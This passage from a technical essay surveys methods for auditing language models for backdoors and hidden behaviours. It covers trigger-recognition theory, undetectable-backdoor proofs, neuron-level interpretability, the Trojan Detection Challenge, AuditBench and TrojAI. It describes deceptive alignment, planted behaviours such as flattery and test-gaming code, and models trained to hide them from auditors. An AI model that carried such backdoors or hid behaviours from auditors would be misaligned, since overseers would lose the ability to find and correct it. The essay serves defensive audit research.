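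They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording can greatly change the estimated rate of harmful replies. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, a paraphrase raised the estimated rate for Llama-3.1-8B from about one in 8 million to 28%. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore weak evidence about similar prompts. The method also requires access to the weights and relies on another model to judge which replies are harmful.

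Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They generate many replies in parallel and pause periodically to sort the unfinished ones into groups, first by the model's internal activity and later by a harmfulness score. They copy replies in groups that have few and drop some from crowded groups, adjusting each reply's statistical weight so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, but well-chosen groups make it more precise.

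In a test with a small story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.2 in 100,000, so 14,336 ordinary samples would usually include none. Estimates from the best version of the new method averaged 1.3 in 100,000, and it was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Individual runs varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the rate itself. On Llama-3.1-8B, the new method gave an estimate of 0.31% for one category of harmful request using 1,024 samples, compared with 0.25% from 10,000 ordinary samples.

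An auditor also needs to know about prompts that nobody has tested. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces a given behaviour, and extrapolate from the highest values. They convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Suppose the top prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million probability of producing the behaviour, and the top prompt in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 probability. The line then predicts a probability of about 1.7% for the top prompt in 100,000.

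Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000. For misuse, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried for this task, 72% were that close, and 34% were too low. In some other tests, they made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had sampled. Angell and colleagues used a similar method to make accurate forecasts for unseen paraphrases. They took their own estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 prompts and predicted the risk from the rest.

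These forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, and that the highest probabilities follow a smooth trend. A backdoor with an exact trigger breaks the second assumption. The planted response can have a negligible probability on every test prompt and a probability near 1 on the trigger, so the ten highest scores would not indicate that the backdoor exists.

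## What access to the weights adds

An auditor who can only send prompts would need about ten million years to rule out every five-token trigger, even at a billion prompts a second. With white-box access, the auditor can also read the weights and observe the model's internal activity on any prompt. How much this helps depends on the task. An auditor may have to decide before release whether a model has a backdoor. A monitor has to decide during use whether the latest input is a trigger. The model's owner may only want to make any hidden behaviours harmless, without finding them.

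Judging a whole model, monitoring it in use and removing its hidden behaviours start from different information. Judging the model means finding a trigger among all possible inputs, or recognising a backdoor's mechanism among billions of weights. Whoever uses the backdoor must supply the trigger, so a monitor doesn't have to search for it. An owner who wants to remove hidden behaviours needs the model's answers not to depend on anything an attacker chose, but doesn't have to find out whether there was an attack.

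### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

Christiano and colleagues analyse the monitor's job as a game between an attacker and a defender. The functions in the game output only yes or no, for example on whether a language model's reply is harmful. The attacker knows the defender's method, and both know the class of functions in use.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
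2. Chance draws the trigger from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function from the same class. It must give the opposite answer to f on the trigger but differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and has to say which it is.

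A defender who guesses is right half the time. The defender can do better only because the trigger is chosen at random after the attacker has committed to f. Suppose every function in the class returns yes on exactly one input. An attacker who saw the trigger first could choose an f that returns yes on it and a backdoored function that returns yes on a different input. Either way, the defender would receive a function that returns yes on a single random input, along with an unrelated input, and could only guess, even though the class has a VC dimension of just 1.

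With a random trigger, the VC dimension d almost completely determines the best probability of winning that a defender can guarantee. The full proof shows that this probability is at least 1 − 15dε and at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that it never falls below one half.

The defender wins by predicting what f would have answered on the input in question. The defender draws m − 1 random inputs, records the received function's answers, and applies a standard prediction method to them. If the attacker altered none of the sampled answers, the prediction is wrong with probability at most d/m. Setting m to about 1/(5ε) keeps the chance of drawing an altered answer to at most one in five.

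The defender repeats this with fresh samples and declares a trigger if most predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. With enough repetitions, altered samples almost never decide the result. The remaining chance of failure is at most 2d/m for a clean function and 4d/m for a backdoored one. These bounds average 3d/m, which is less than 15dε.

The limit on the defender comes from a set of d inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker labels them at random and then flips the trigger's label. The result is still a random labelling, so the defender cannot tell from it whether a label was flipped. Once ε reaches 1/(d − 1), the attacker can ensure that no defender does better than guessing.

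Christiano and colleagues also describe a defence in which the defender picks a random function close to the suspect one and checks whether the two agree on the input. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor, but the defender needs only one such function instead of many rounds of relearning the function from samples. They suggest that small random changes to a network's weights might produce a good enough substitute for the random function.

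### The trigger rates that neither method covers

The example model's weights hold B = 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits, so its VC dimension d is at most B by the counting limit. If d equals B, the defender's guarantee beats guessing only when ε is below about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³. If d is close to B, a better proof can't raise that threshold much, because the attacker can force the defender to guess once ε reaches about 8 × 10⁻¹².

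By the 3/n rule, a million clean replies in random testing exclude only trigger rates above 3 × 10⁻⁶. The table shows how often a behaviour would appear in ChatGPT's reported traffic of 2.5 billion messages a day if those messages followed the same distribution as the test prompts.

| Trigger rate | Appearances in use | What covers it |
|---|---|---|
| Above 3 × 10⁻⁶ | More than 7,500 a day | A million clean replies |
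| 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | From one in four years to 7,500 a day | Neither |
| 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ | From one in 210 years to one in four years | The theorem, with less than 99% confidence |
| Below 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | Less than one in 210 years | The theorem, with at least 99% confidence |

The uncovered range spans a factor of more than ten million. It includes behaviours that would affect thousands of users a day and others that users might not encounter for years. A test with 3 billion clean replies would lower the upper end to one in a billion, but the range would still span a factor of nearly 4,000.

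The gap between the two methods exists because large networks are so flexible. A single threshold unit with 4,096 weights has a VC dimension of only 4,096, so the theorem's method does better than guessing for any rate below about 8 × 10⁻⁶. A million clean samples rule out rates above 3 × 10⁻⁶, so the two methods together cover every rate for this unit.

An exact five-token trigger has a rate of about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ among random five-token strings. The theorem guarantees near-certain recognition of this trigger, though prompting would practically never find it. The guarantee would still be about 98.9% if the backdoored model deviated on 1.9 billion such strings. But it applies only if the trigger is drawn at random from the same distribution that defines ε, and real attackers can choose their own triggers.

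The voting method is also far from practical. Its prediction step takes exponential time, and reaching 99% confidence requires about 38 trillion sample replies per vote, equal to 42 years of ChatGPT's reported traffic. The theorem shows that the necessary information exists, but an auditor still needs a feasible way to extract it.

### Defences that have to run quickly

Christiano and colleagues show that the voting method becomes an efficient defence for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, no such defence exists for general circuits, which can carry out any computation of reasonable size. No efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, even if the backdoored circuit differs from the original on a single input. One of the assumptions is that software can obfuscate a program, scrambling it so thoroughly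 that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it started from.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network obfuscated in this strict sense, though trained networks are hard to read. An auditor may also have the training data and records of the training process, which the defender in the game does not have. Christiano and colleagues think this information might be enough to recognise a trigger despite the obfuscation.

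Decision trees are much easier to defend against backdoors. A decision tree applies a series of yes/no tests to its input, and the results lead to a leaf that holds the output. If all inputs are equally likely, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them reaches a leaf that depends on k input variables. A backdoor that affects very few inputs must therefore involve a deep leaf, in either the original tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger rarely lands on a deep leaf of the original tree, so landing on a deep leaf is a warning sign.

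For a tree with 1,000 leaves and a trigger rate below one in ten billion, the defender can flag any input whose path depends on 17 or more variables and be right at least 99% of the time. This takes only one evaluation of the tree.

Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it examines how the function computes its answer instead of learning from its answers on other inputs. The defence doesn't carry over easily to other functions. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simpler one on a single input, yet at every gate, each possible pattern of incoming signals occurs on at least one in eight random inputs. A monitor looking for unusual activity at individual gates would therefore miss the trigger. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the backdoor, but the defender has to know how to rewrite it.

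Mechanistic defences matter most when nobody planted the behaviour. Christiano and colleagues use backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model would learn to cooperate when it detects signs of training and to act differently otherwise. That trigger isn't chosen at random, so their guarantee doesn't apply. They are also wary of defences that relearn the model's behaviour from samples, because a similar learning process produced the problem. A method that recognised the mechanism the model uses to detect training would avoid this weakness.

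### Judging a whole model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient test of the weights can detect certain backdoors. The proof covers only two kinds of model, random Fourier feature models and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that no test can reliably detect certain backdoors in some deep feedforward networks, even with unlimited computing time. These networks take discrete inputs, compress them with a fixed random first layer, and roughly preserve distances in the later layers.

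The example model is a transformer and fits neither description, so these theorems don't show that its backdoors are undetectable. They do rule out a test that reliably finds every backdoor in every kind of network, so an auditor who claims that a model is clean has to rely on something specific to that model or its training.

Whether a defender can learn a backdoor's trigger rule can depend on how the backdoor got into the model. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training can learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. An attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

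Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was designed to be hard to learn. In another test, the defender needed about as many exact labels as the attacker. Labels from an existing method for recovering triggers also worked for moderately complex rules, but the defender needed more of them as the rules became more complex.

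The defender must already have examples of triggers, which an auditor looking for an unknown backdoor doesn't have. Kaneko therefore treats reconstructing a trigger rule separately from detecting a backdoor, bringing it out once, or removing it. Reconstruction is most useful after an incident has revealed some triggers and the auditor needs to find the rest.

### Removing behaviours without finding them

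An owner can remove hidden behaviours without first detecting them. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them. Their methods build on an older technique for correcting unreliable programs.

Suppose a program for modular addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it to add the two results, which cancels u. At least one of the three calculations goes wrong up to 39% of the time, but after 101 repetitions with new random numbers, the majority answer is wrong only about 1% of the time. An attacker who corrupted the answer to x + y gains nothing, because the user almost never computes that sum directly.

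The 2024 paper applies this idea to models whose correct answers are close to a linear function of the inputs. To get a safe answer for one input, the defender queries the model at two random points on a line through that input and extrapolates from the results. The defender repeats this many times and takes the median of the estimates. This requires no labelled data, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of input variables.

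However, extrapolation magnifies small errors. With 4,096 input variables, guaranteeing an answer to within 1 unit requires a model accurate to within about 1/82,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs. The method also works for polynomials of degree k in n variables, but errors can then grow by a factor of order (nk²)ᵏ. For 4,096 variables and degree 3, that is about 50 trillion, before multiplying by an unknown constant.

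Another method produces a whole clean model. It works when a few strong patterns largely determine the correct answers, as in shallow decision trees and functions of only a few variables. The defender uses the suspect model only to identify which patterns matter, then measures their strength on trusted data. The result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplied.

None of these methods needs the weights, but they all require that the task has a known, simple structure and that the attacker can't change the correct answers. The attacker may choose the input but not the task, whereas in the game that Christiano and colleagues analyse, the attacker chooses the task and the input is random. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could work in practice. The guarantees don't cover the example model, because a language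 model's answers to open-ended prompts don't follow a linear function or a short list of patterns.

Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) consider some more general remedies for undetectable backdoors. A client could supply the random numbers used in training and demand proof that the trainer followed the agreed procedure. This helps only if the client already knows how to train the model and is just buying computing power. Further training by the client might disrupt a backdoor, but the researchers prove that some backdoors survive it. Adding random noise to inputs can neutralise a backdoor if the client knows how far a triggering input may differ from an ordinary one.

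### Proving how a model behaves

With the weights, an auditor could in principle prove what a model does without running it on every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this on small transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers, trained to pick the largest of several numbers. The researchers used mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's parts produce its behaviour, to explain how the models worked, then turned those explanations into proofs of lower bounds on the models' accuracy.

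*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method, in which a checking program uses the weights and a proposed explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy over a stated distribution of inputs. A good explanation allows a shorter proof and a higher minimum. If the explanation is wrong or leaves out something important, the proof has to allow for the worst case, so the minimum falls.

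The main obstacle is that explanations never account for every detail of the weights. The leftover errors have no pattern that a proof could exploit, so the proof has to allow for their worst possible combination, and these allowances compound from step to step. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests settling for guarantees about typical cases. That could make proofs feasible for larger models, but the guarantees could miss hidden behaviours, which are untypical by definition.

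An accuracy guarantee also has to be extremely tight to exclude backdoors. A proof that a model behaves correctly on 99.9999% of inputs would still allow a trigger rate of one in a million, and an auditor can get a similar limit from 3 million clean replies. To rule out a single exact trigger among random five-token strings, the guaranteed accuracy would have to be within about 3 × 10⁻²⁴ of perfect. A proof could reach this level without 3 × 10²³ test prompts, if somebody found a good enough explanation.

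### Listing what is inside

An auditor could also list what each part of a network does and look for items that shouldn't be there. The natural units for such a list are the neurons in the feed-forward layers. Qwen3-8B, a public model about the size of the example model, has 442,368 of them, according to the website *Neuron Persona Library*. The site's makers artificially activated each neuron and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI.

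Several studies from late 2026 suggest that a list of neurons may be more readable than many researchers had thought. They had doubted for years that it would be readable, because superposition seemed to mix unrelated concepts in the same neuron. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined Qwen3-32B and counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. About 90% of these halves had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata cautions that the figures depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the count includes.

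In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changes to many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given a description, another model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When a neuron was switched off, simulating it from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This lets auditors search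 beyond inputs that have already occurred.

An auditor with an earlier version of the model can focus on what changed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), comparing neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that the training had introduced. The study also found that most methods for making models "unlearn" hazardous knowledge appear to hide it instead of removing it. A list of the model's internal parts might therefore reveal knowledge that would be missing from a list of its responses to ordinary prompts.

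### What a complete list would require

A list of neurons could support an exhaustive audit only if it left no room for an undescribed behaviour. If 2% of the neuron halves in a model the size of Qwen3-8B were unexplained, that would be about 17,700 halves. By Gardner's calculation, a single unit of realistic size can hold about 200 rare triggers, so even one unexplained neuron could hold many triggers that the list doesn't describe.

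The list would have to cover more than neurons. In Gaperon-8B, for example, attention heads recognise the Latin trigger. A list of feed-forward neurons could include the ones that produce French at the end and still omit those heads.

Each description would also have to hold on untested inputs. If a behaviour never appears in 10 billion tokens of text, the 3/n rule excludes only rates above 3 in 10 billion per token. In response to the studies of neurons, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that interpretability was supposed to help identify problems before they appear in use. Descriptions based on ordinary text are weakest for those problems.

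Small average errors can hide rare behaviours too. Tigges and colleagues found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the model's specialised feed-forward blocks raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. If the loss averages 2 per token, that is a rise of 0.058. If switching off a backdoor's mechanism raised the loss by 10 on one token in a million, the average would rise by only 0.00001. An auditor relying on average loss could therefore discard a backdoor's mechanism along with the weak activations without noticing.

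Larger models also have more activity to explain. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

An auditor could have a correct description of every neuron and still not know what the neurons do together. In Read's formula, every gate behaves normally, and the backdoor comes from how the gates are connected. Qwen3-8B has about 98 billion pairs of neurons, so an auditor can't check every combination individually and would need a proof that the unexamined ones are harmless.

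The counting argument also limits how much information any readable list can hold. A 40-token description carries at most about 624 bits, so 884,736 descriptions, one for each half of every neuron, carry at most 5.5 × 10⁸ bits. That is between 2% and 7% of what the example model can store by the working estimates. Short descriptions can cover general rules and common knowledge, because a phrase like "capital cities" refers to many facts the reader can look up, but they can't summarise arbitrary triggers in this way. If a model's weights held 5.8 million unrelated backdoors at 50 bits each, a complete list would need 290 million bits for the backdoors alone, however clearly each neuron could be described.

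## Testing an audit on planted behaviours and stating what it shows

An auditor cannot prove that the example model has no hidden behaviours left by testing any feasible number of prompts or by examining a readable list of its parts. But the auditor can measure how much a particular audit finds by running it on a model in which someone else has planted and recorded behaviours. Researchers have done this with thousands of models. Audits have found anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the planted behaviours, depending on what was planted and what counted as finding it.

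### A thousand backdoors in one small model

The organisers of the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters to respond to 1,000 secret triggers, ten for each of 100 target outputs, such as a command that changes a computer's settings. ("Trojan" is another word for a backdoor.) According to Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, entrants received the weights, all 100 targets, and the triggers for 20 of them for practice. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 targets, using no more computing than one A100 graphics processor can do in two days.

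These backdoors were hard to find even though they came nowhere near filling the model's capacity. By the measurements described earlier, a model of this size can store between 1.4 billion bits (1 per parameter) and 5 billion bits (3.6 per parameter). At about 50 bits per backdoor, all 1,000 need 50,000 bits, or 0.001% to 0.004% of capacity. Storing every trigger and target word for word, at 20 random tokens per backdoor, would take about 343,000 bits, which is still less than 0.03% of the lower capacity estimate.

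The organisers scored each entry in two ways, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forced-output score measured how closely the model's output on the entrant's strings matched the target. The recall score measured how much wording each real trigger shared with the entrant's closest guess. Unrelated sentences also share some words and short phrases, so a recall of 0.16 doesn't mean that an entrant found 16% of the triggers.

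The winning team scored 0.987 for forced outputs but only 0.167 for recall. According to Maloyan and colleagues, submitting random sentences that resemble the practice triggers would give a recall between 0.14 and 0.17. Maloyan puts this baseline at about 0.14 in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026). The winning team's recall was therefore at most about 0.03 better than guessing, and possibly no better.

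The team used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which starts from an arbitrary string and uses the weights to estimate which token swaps would make the target output more likely. It then tries a sample of those swaps, keeps the best one and repeats. The published version scored 0.068 for forced outputs and 0.109 for recall. The team's improvements made it about 15 times better at forcing outputs but barely helped it find the real triggers, because the search accepts any string that produces the target output.

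### Triggers that nobody planted

Maloyan and colleagues call the other working strings unintended triggers. A model can be expected to have many of them, because it has far more possible inputs than short outputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000²⁰ strings of 20 tokens but only 50,000⁵ replies of five tokens. If each string always produces the same reply, an average of 50,000¹⁵, or about 3 × 10⁷⁰, strings produce each five-token reply. Most strings produce ordinary phrases, but even a tiny share of them would give a strange reply a huge number of triggers.

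Unintended triggers make the number of working strings unreliable as a count of planted backdoors. Each team submitted 20 strings per target, or 1,600 for the 80 targets, and nearly all of the winning team's strings worked. An auditor who counted them would report about 1,600 backdoors, twice the 800 that the organisers had planted for those targets, and could raise the number further by searching for longer. Counting targets gives the correct figure of 80, but only because the organisers supplied the list, and a real auditor rarely knows which outputs an attacker wanted.

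A working string also doesn't prove that anybody planted a backdoor, since similar searches can force strange outputs from ordinary models. One team proposed testing how tightly a known backdoor is tied to its trigger by starting a search at the real trigger and checking whether small changes to it work better. In the organisers' practice models, the search easily found better triggers. In the final models, improvements took longer to find, but the real triggers were still not consistently better than slightly altered versions. A search for the strongest trigger can therefore move away from the planted one even if it starts there.

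### Removing one backdoor can remove others

Counts also change when a developer fixes what an audit has found. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, a study by researchers at Inria, Sorbonne University and Thales, tested this on six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama and Gaperon families. Each model had eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three rare words. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from their original training. The researchers planted the rest in 50 training steps, with about 500 examples per backdoor.

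They then removed one backdoor at a time. About 200 of the examples in each removal run contained the trigger in ordinary text that continued as if the trigger weren't there. A control run used the same kind of text without triggers. The researchers tested every trigger on 1,000 new passages before and after each run.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor also suppressed the French one, and so did removing either the backdoor that changed the text to capitals or the one that changed it to lower case. All eight backdoors still worked after the control run, so further training alone didn't explain the suppression. The two backdoors that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE" still worked almost every time after any other kind of backdoor was removed. The researchers suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a more robust mechanism than a change of style or language.

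To explain the pattern, they measured how much each removal changed the activity of every attention head and feed-forward block when the model read a given trigger. Removing one backdoor usually suppressed another if it changed the model in nearly the same way as removing the other backdoor directly. Across the four Qwen and Llama models, the average rank correlation between this similarity and the suppression of the other backdoor was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. An auditor can't use this measure to check whether an unknown backdoor has gone, because the comparison requires removing that backdoor separately.

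In Gaperon-8B, removing the lower-case backdoor, which the researchers had added later, also weakened the language backdoors from the original training. They therefore propose that developers plant and then remove their own backdoors, in the hope of disabling any that an attacker has left. The evidence for this is limited because all the triggers had the same form. The models may have learned to ignore any sequence of three rare words, which would not disable a backdoor that responds to a date or a topic.

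### Auditors who don't know what to look for

*AuditBench* is closer to a real audit, because the auditor has no list of targets. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a habit of inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two versions of the model, one trained on example conversations and the other on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour. They then trained each version not to confess, once with a milder method and once with a tougher one that penalised confessions as well as rewarding answers that avoided them. The benchmark therefore has 56 models, four for each behaviour.

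The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write up to 25,000 tokens while investigating a model and then had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if at least one guess was right, however many were wrong. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat and batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
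| Chat and batches of messages that the model writes as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of replies with a forced opening | 51.6% |
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries of tests by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second model to write up to 100 varied prompts at a time. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same three techniques did no better than chat alone.

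Success also depended heavily on how the researchers trained the model. Averaged over all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained with documents and the milder method, but only 22.2% on models trained with conversations and the tougher method. On this second, harder group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 made the agent's results worse. Tools that use the model's internal activity raised the average from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but lowered it by nearly four points on the harder one.

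Averages hide large differences between behaviours. With chat alone, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users who are wrong in only 17. With Petri's summaries, it identified the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the tendency to defer in 41.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest several reasons for it. The agent never used the basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Some tools also gave misleading output. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model only about a third as often as agents without them. Agents also failed to draw the right conclusion from good evidence. In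 one case, an interpretability tool pointed to the input and output formats of programming contests. The hidden behaviour was writing code that passed a particular set of tests without solving the problem, but the agent asked only general questions about coding. A developer who wants to know how well an audit works therefore has to test the whole process, including the people or agents who interpret the results.

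These models may be easier to audit than real ones, because brief training on a single behaviour leaves clear traces inside a model, while a behaviour that develops gradually over ordinary training may not leave them. The base model also had its own quirks, so an agent could report a real problem and still fail because nobody had planted it.

### Perfect scores on a small test

The largest exercise of this kind was TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) presents its final results. The organisers trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, for tasks that included recognising images, detecting malicious software and answering questions. Competing teams submitted programs to estimate the probability that a given model contained a backdoor. These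 programs ran without internet access on models the teams had never seen.

The main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Many detectors scored above 0.9, but methods that looked for statistical oddities in the weights became less reliable as models grew. Searching for a trigger worked better on large models, though it took much more computation.

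Large language models were a small part of the programme. They appeared in rounds of 24, 147 and 23 models, and the last round tested removal instead of detection. In the round with 24 models, the best detectors from four teams scored perfectly on the 12 test models. If six of those contained backdoors, a detector that normally catches only 61% of backdoored models would still have a 5% chance of catching all six.

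That round was also easier because the organisers had trained the models on fixed trigger phrases, and the models learned the phrases as well as the responses. Given the word "mercury", for example, one model would complete its own trigger by writing "laboratory thermometer". In the next round, the organisers used backdoors that changed the meaning of a reply, for example by making the model answer a question and then drift into an advertisement.

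A further test used 12 models that the organisers had excluded from the official round because their triggers worked less than 95% of the time. The four detectors with perfect scores varied widely on these weaker backdoors, and the worst did little better than guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors had reduced the typical detector's score by less than 0.05, so a detector's performance on one kind of model is a poor guide to its performance on another.

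Detection also depended on small details of how the backdoor was planted. A simple classifier that read a model's internal activity could detect a triggered backdoor almost perfectly, with an average score of 0.998, if the planted response had always come straight after the trigger in training. The average fell to 0.865 if the response could come anywhere later in the text.

Clean models caused false alarms throughout the programme. Some had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, which can work like triggers although nobody planted them. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts natural trojans. A detector that flags such a shortcut has found a real weakness but not an attack, so an auditor has to decide beforehand whether to count that finding.

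### Using planted behaviours to estimate what is missing

A developer can use the same approach to estimate how many hidden behaviours an audit has missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by releasing tagged fish and seeing what share of them turn up in a later catch. Here, the tagged fish are planted behaviours, or seeds:

1. One team writes seeds of the kind that the audit is supposed to find. It varies how it trains them and how reliably they work.
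2. That team plants the seeds in a copy of the model and checks that each one works. It also prepares a copy with the same amount of harmless extra training, to show how often the auditors report something that isn't there.
3. A separate team audits the copies with its usual tools, time and budget, without knowing how many seeds there are or what they do.
4. The first team matches the findings to the seeds, using rules it wrote before the audit. It tests every other finding on the original model, in case the planting itself caused the behaviour.
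5. The developer divides the number of confirmed unplanted behaviours by the share of seeds that the auditors found.

Suppose the auditors find 12 of 20 planted behaviours, or 60%, and three that nobody planted. If they also find 60% of the unplanted behaviours, there are probably about 3 / 0.6 = 5 of those, so about two remain unfound. At about 50 bits each, the planted behaviours would take up only about 1,000 of the billions of bits the example model can store, so they wouldn't crowd out anything else.

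The estimate of two is very uncertain. Suppose that the original model has N unplanted behaviours and that the audit is equally likely to find any of them or any of the seeds. Every possible group of 15 from the 20 + N behaviours then has the same chance of being the group that the auditors found. The chance that three or fewer of the 15 are unplanted is

the sum over k from 0 to 3 of C(N, k) × C(20, 15 − k) / C(20 + N, 15),

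where C(a, b) means "a choose b", as in the counting limit. This is 5.9% if N is 12 and 4.1% if N is 13. With 95% confidence, there are therefore at most 12 unplanted behaviours, of which nine are still missing. More seeds would improve this limit only slightly. Even if the auditors knew that they catch exactly 60% of behaviours, up to seven could still be missing, because three findings are too few for a precise estimate.

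The table gives the results for some other outcomes.

| Seeds found | Unplanted behaviours found | Estimated number missing | Most that could be missing (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 | 3 | 2 | 9 |
| 20 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 of 20 | 0 | 0 | 67 |

When the auditors find no unplanted behaviours, the simple estimate is zero divided by the share of seeds they found, which is zero even if they missed nearly all the seeds. Only the upper limit is then informative, and it ranges from zero to 67. To rule out even one missed unplanted behaviour with 95% confidence, the auditors need at least 19 seeds and must find them all. With 19 seeds and one unplanted behaviour, there is a one-in-20 chance that the only behaviour they miss is the unplanted one.

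### When seeds are easier to find than real behaviours

All these figures assume that real behaviours are as easy to find as seeds, and the *AuditBench* results show how wrong this assumption can be. The agent in that study succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest models and 22.2% on the hardest. If a developer's seeds resemble the easiest models and the real behaviours resemble the hardest, three unplanted findings would lead to an estimate of about six behaviours in total, when the more likely number is 13 or 14. The developer would report three undiscovered behaviours instead of ten or eleven.

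Real behaviours that the audit can't find at all don't affect the estimate. If the original model also contained 100 backdoors that each required an exact password, auditors who only chat with it would almost certainly find none of them. They would still report finding 12 seeds and three unplanted behaviours, and would estimate that two were missing when the true number was about 102.

Estimating each kind of behaviour separately reduces this problem. Suppose that ten of the 20 seeds were policies tied to a topic and ten were passwords, and that the auditors found all ten policies but only two passwords. Suppose too that the three unplanted findings were all topic policies. The combined estimate would still be two undiscovered behaviours of unspecified kind. Separate estimates would suggest that no topic policies remain undiscovered, with an upper limit of two, but that as many as 32 passwords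 could.

The developer also has to define what counts as finding a seed. The winning team in the Trojan Detection Challenge would have found nearly every seed if it only had to force the planted output, but hardly any if it had to recover the planted trigger. The definition should match the audit's purpose. Knowing the output may be enough to decide against releasing a model, but a developer who wants to block the trigger has to know what it is.

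Planting all the seeds in one copy of the model saves work but can distort the result. Entrants in the challenge found that they could search for one target's trigger much faster if they started from another target's trigger, even when the two had nothing in common. Auditors who find one seed by luck could therefore find many others quickly, without getting better at finding unplanted behaviours. Using a separate copy for each seed, as *AuditBench* does, avoids this problem but requires 20 audits.

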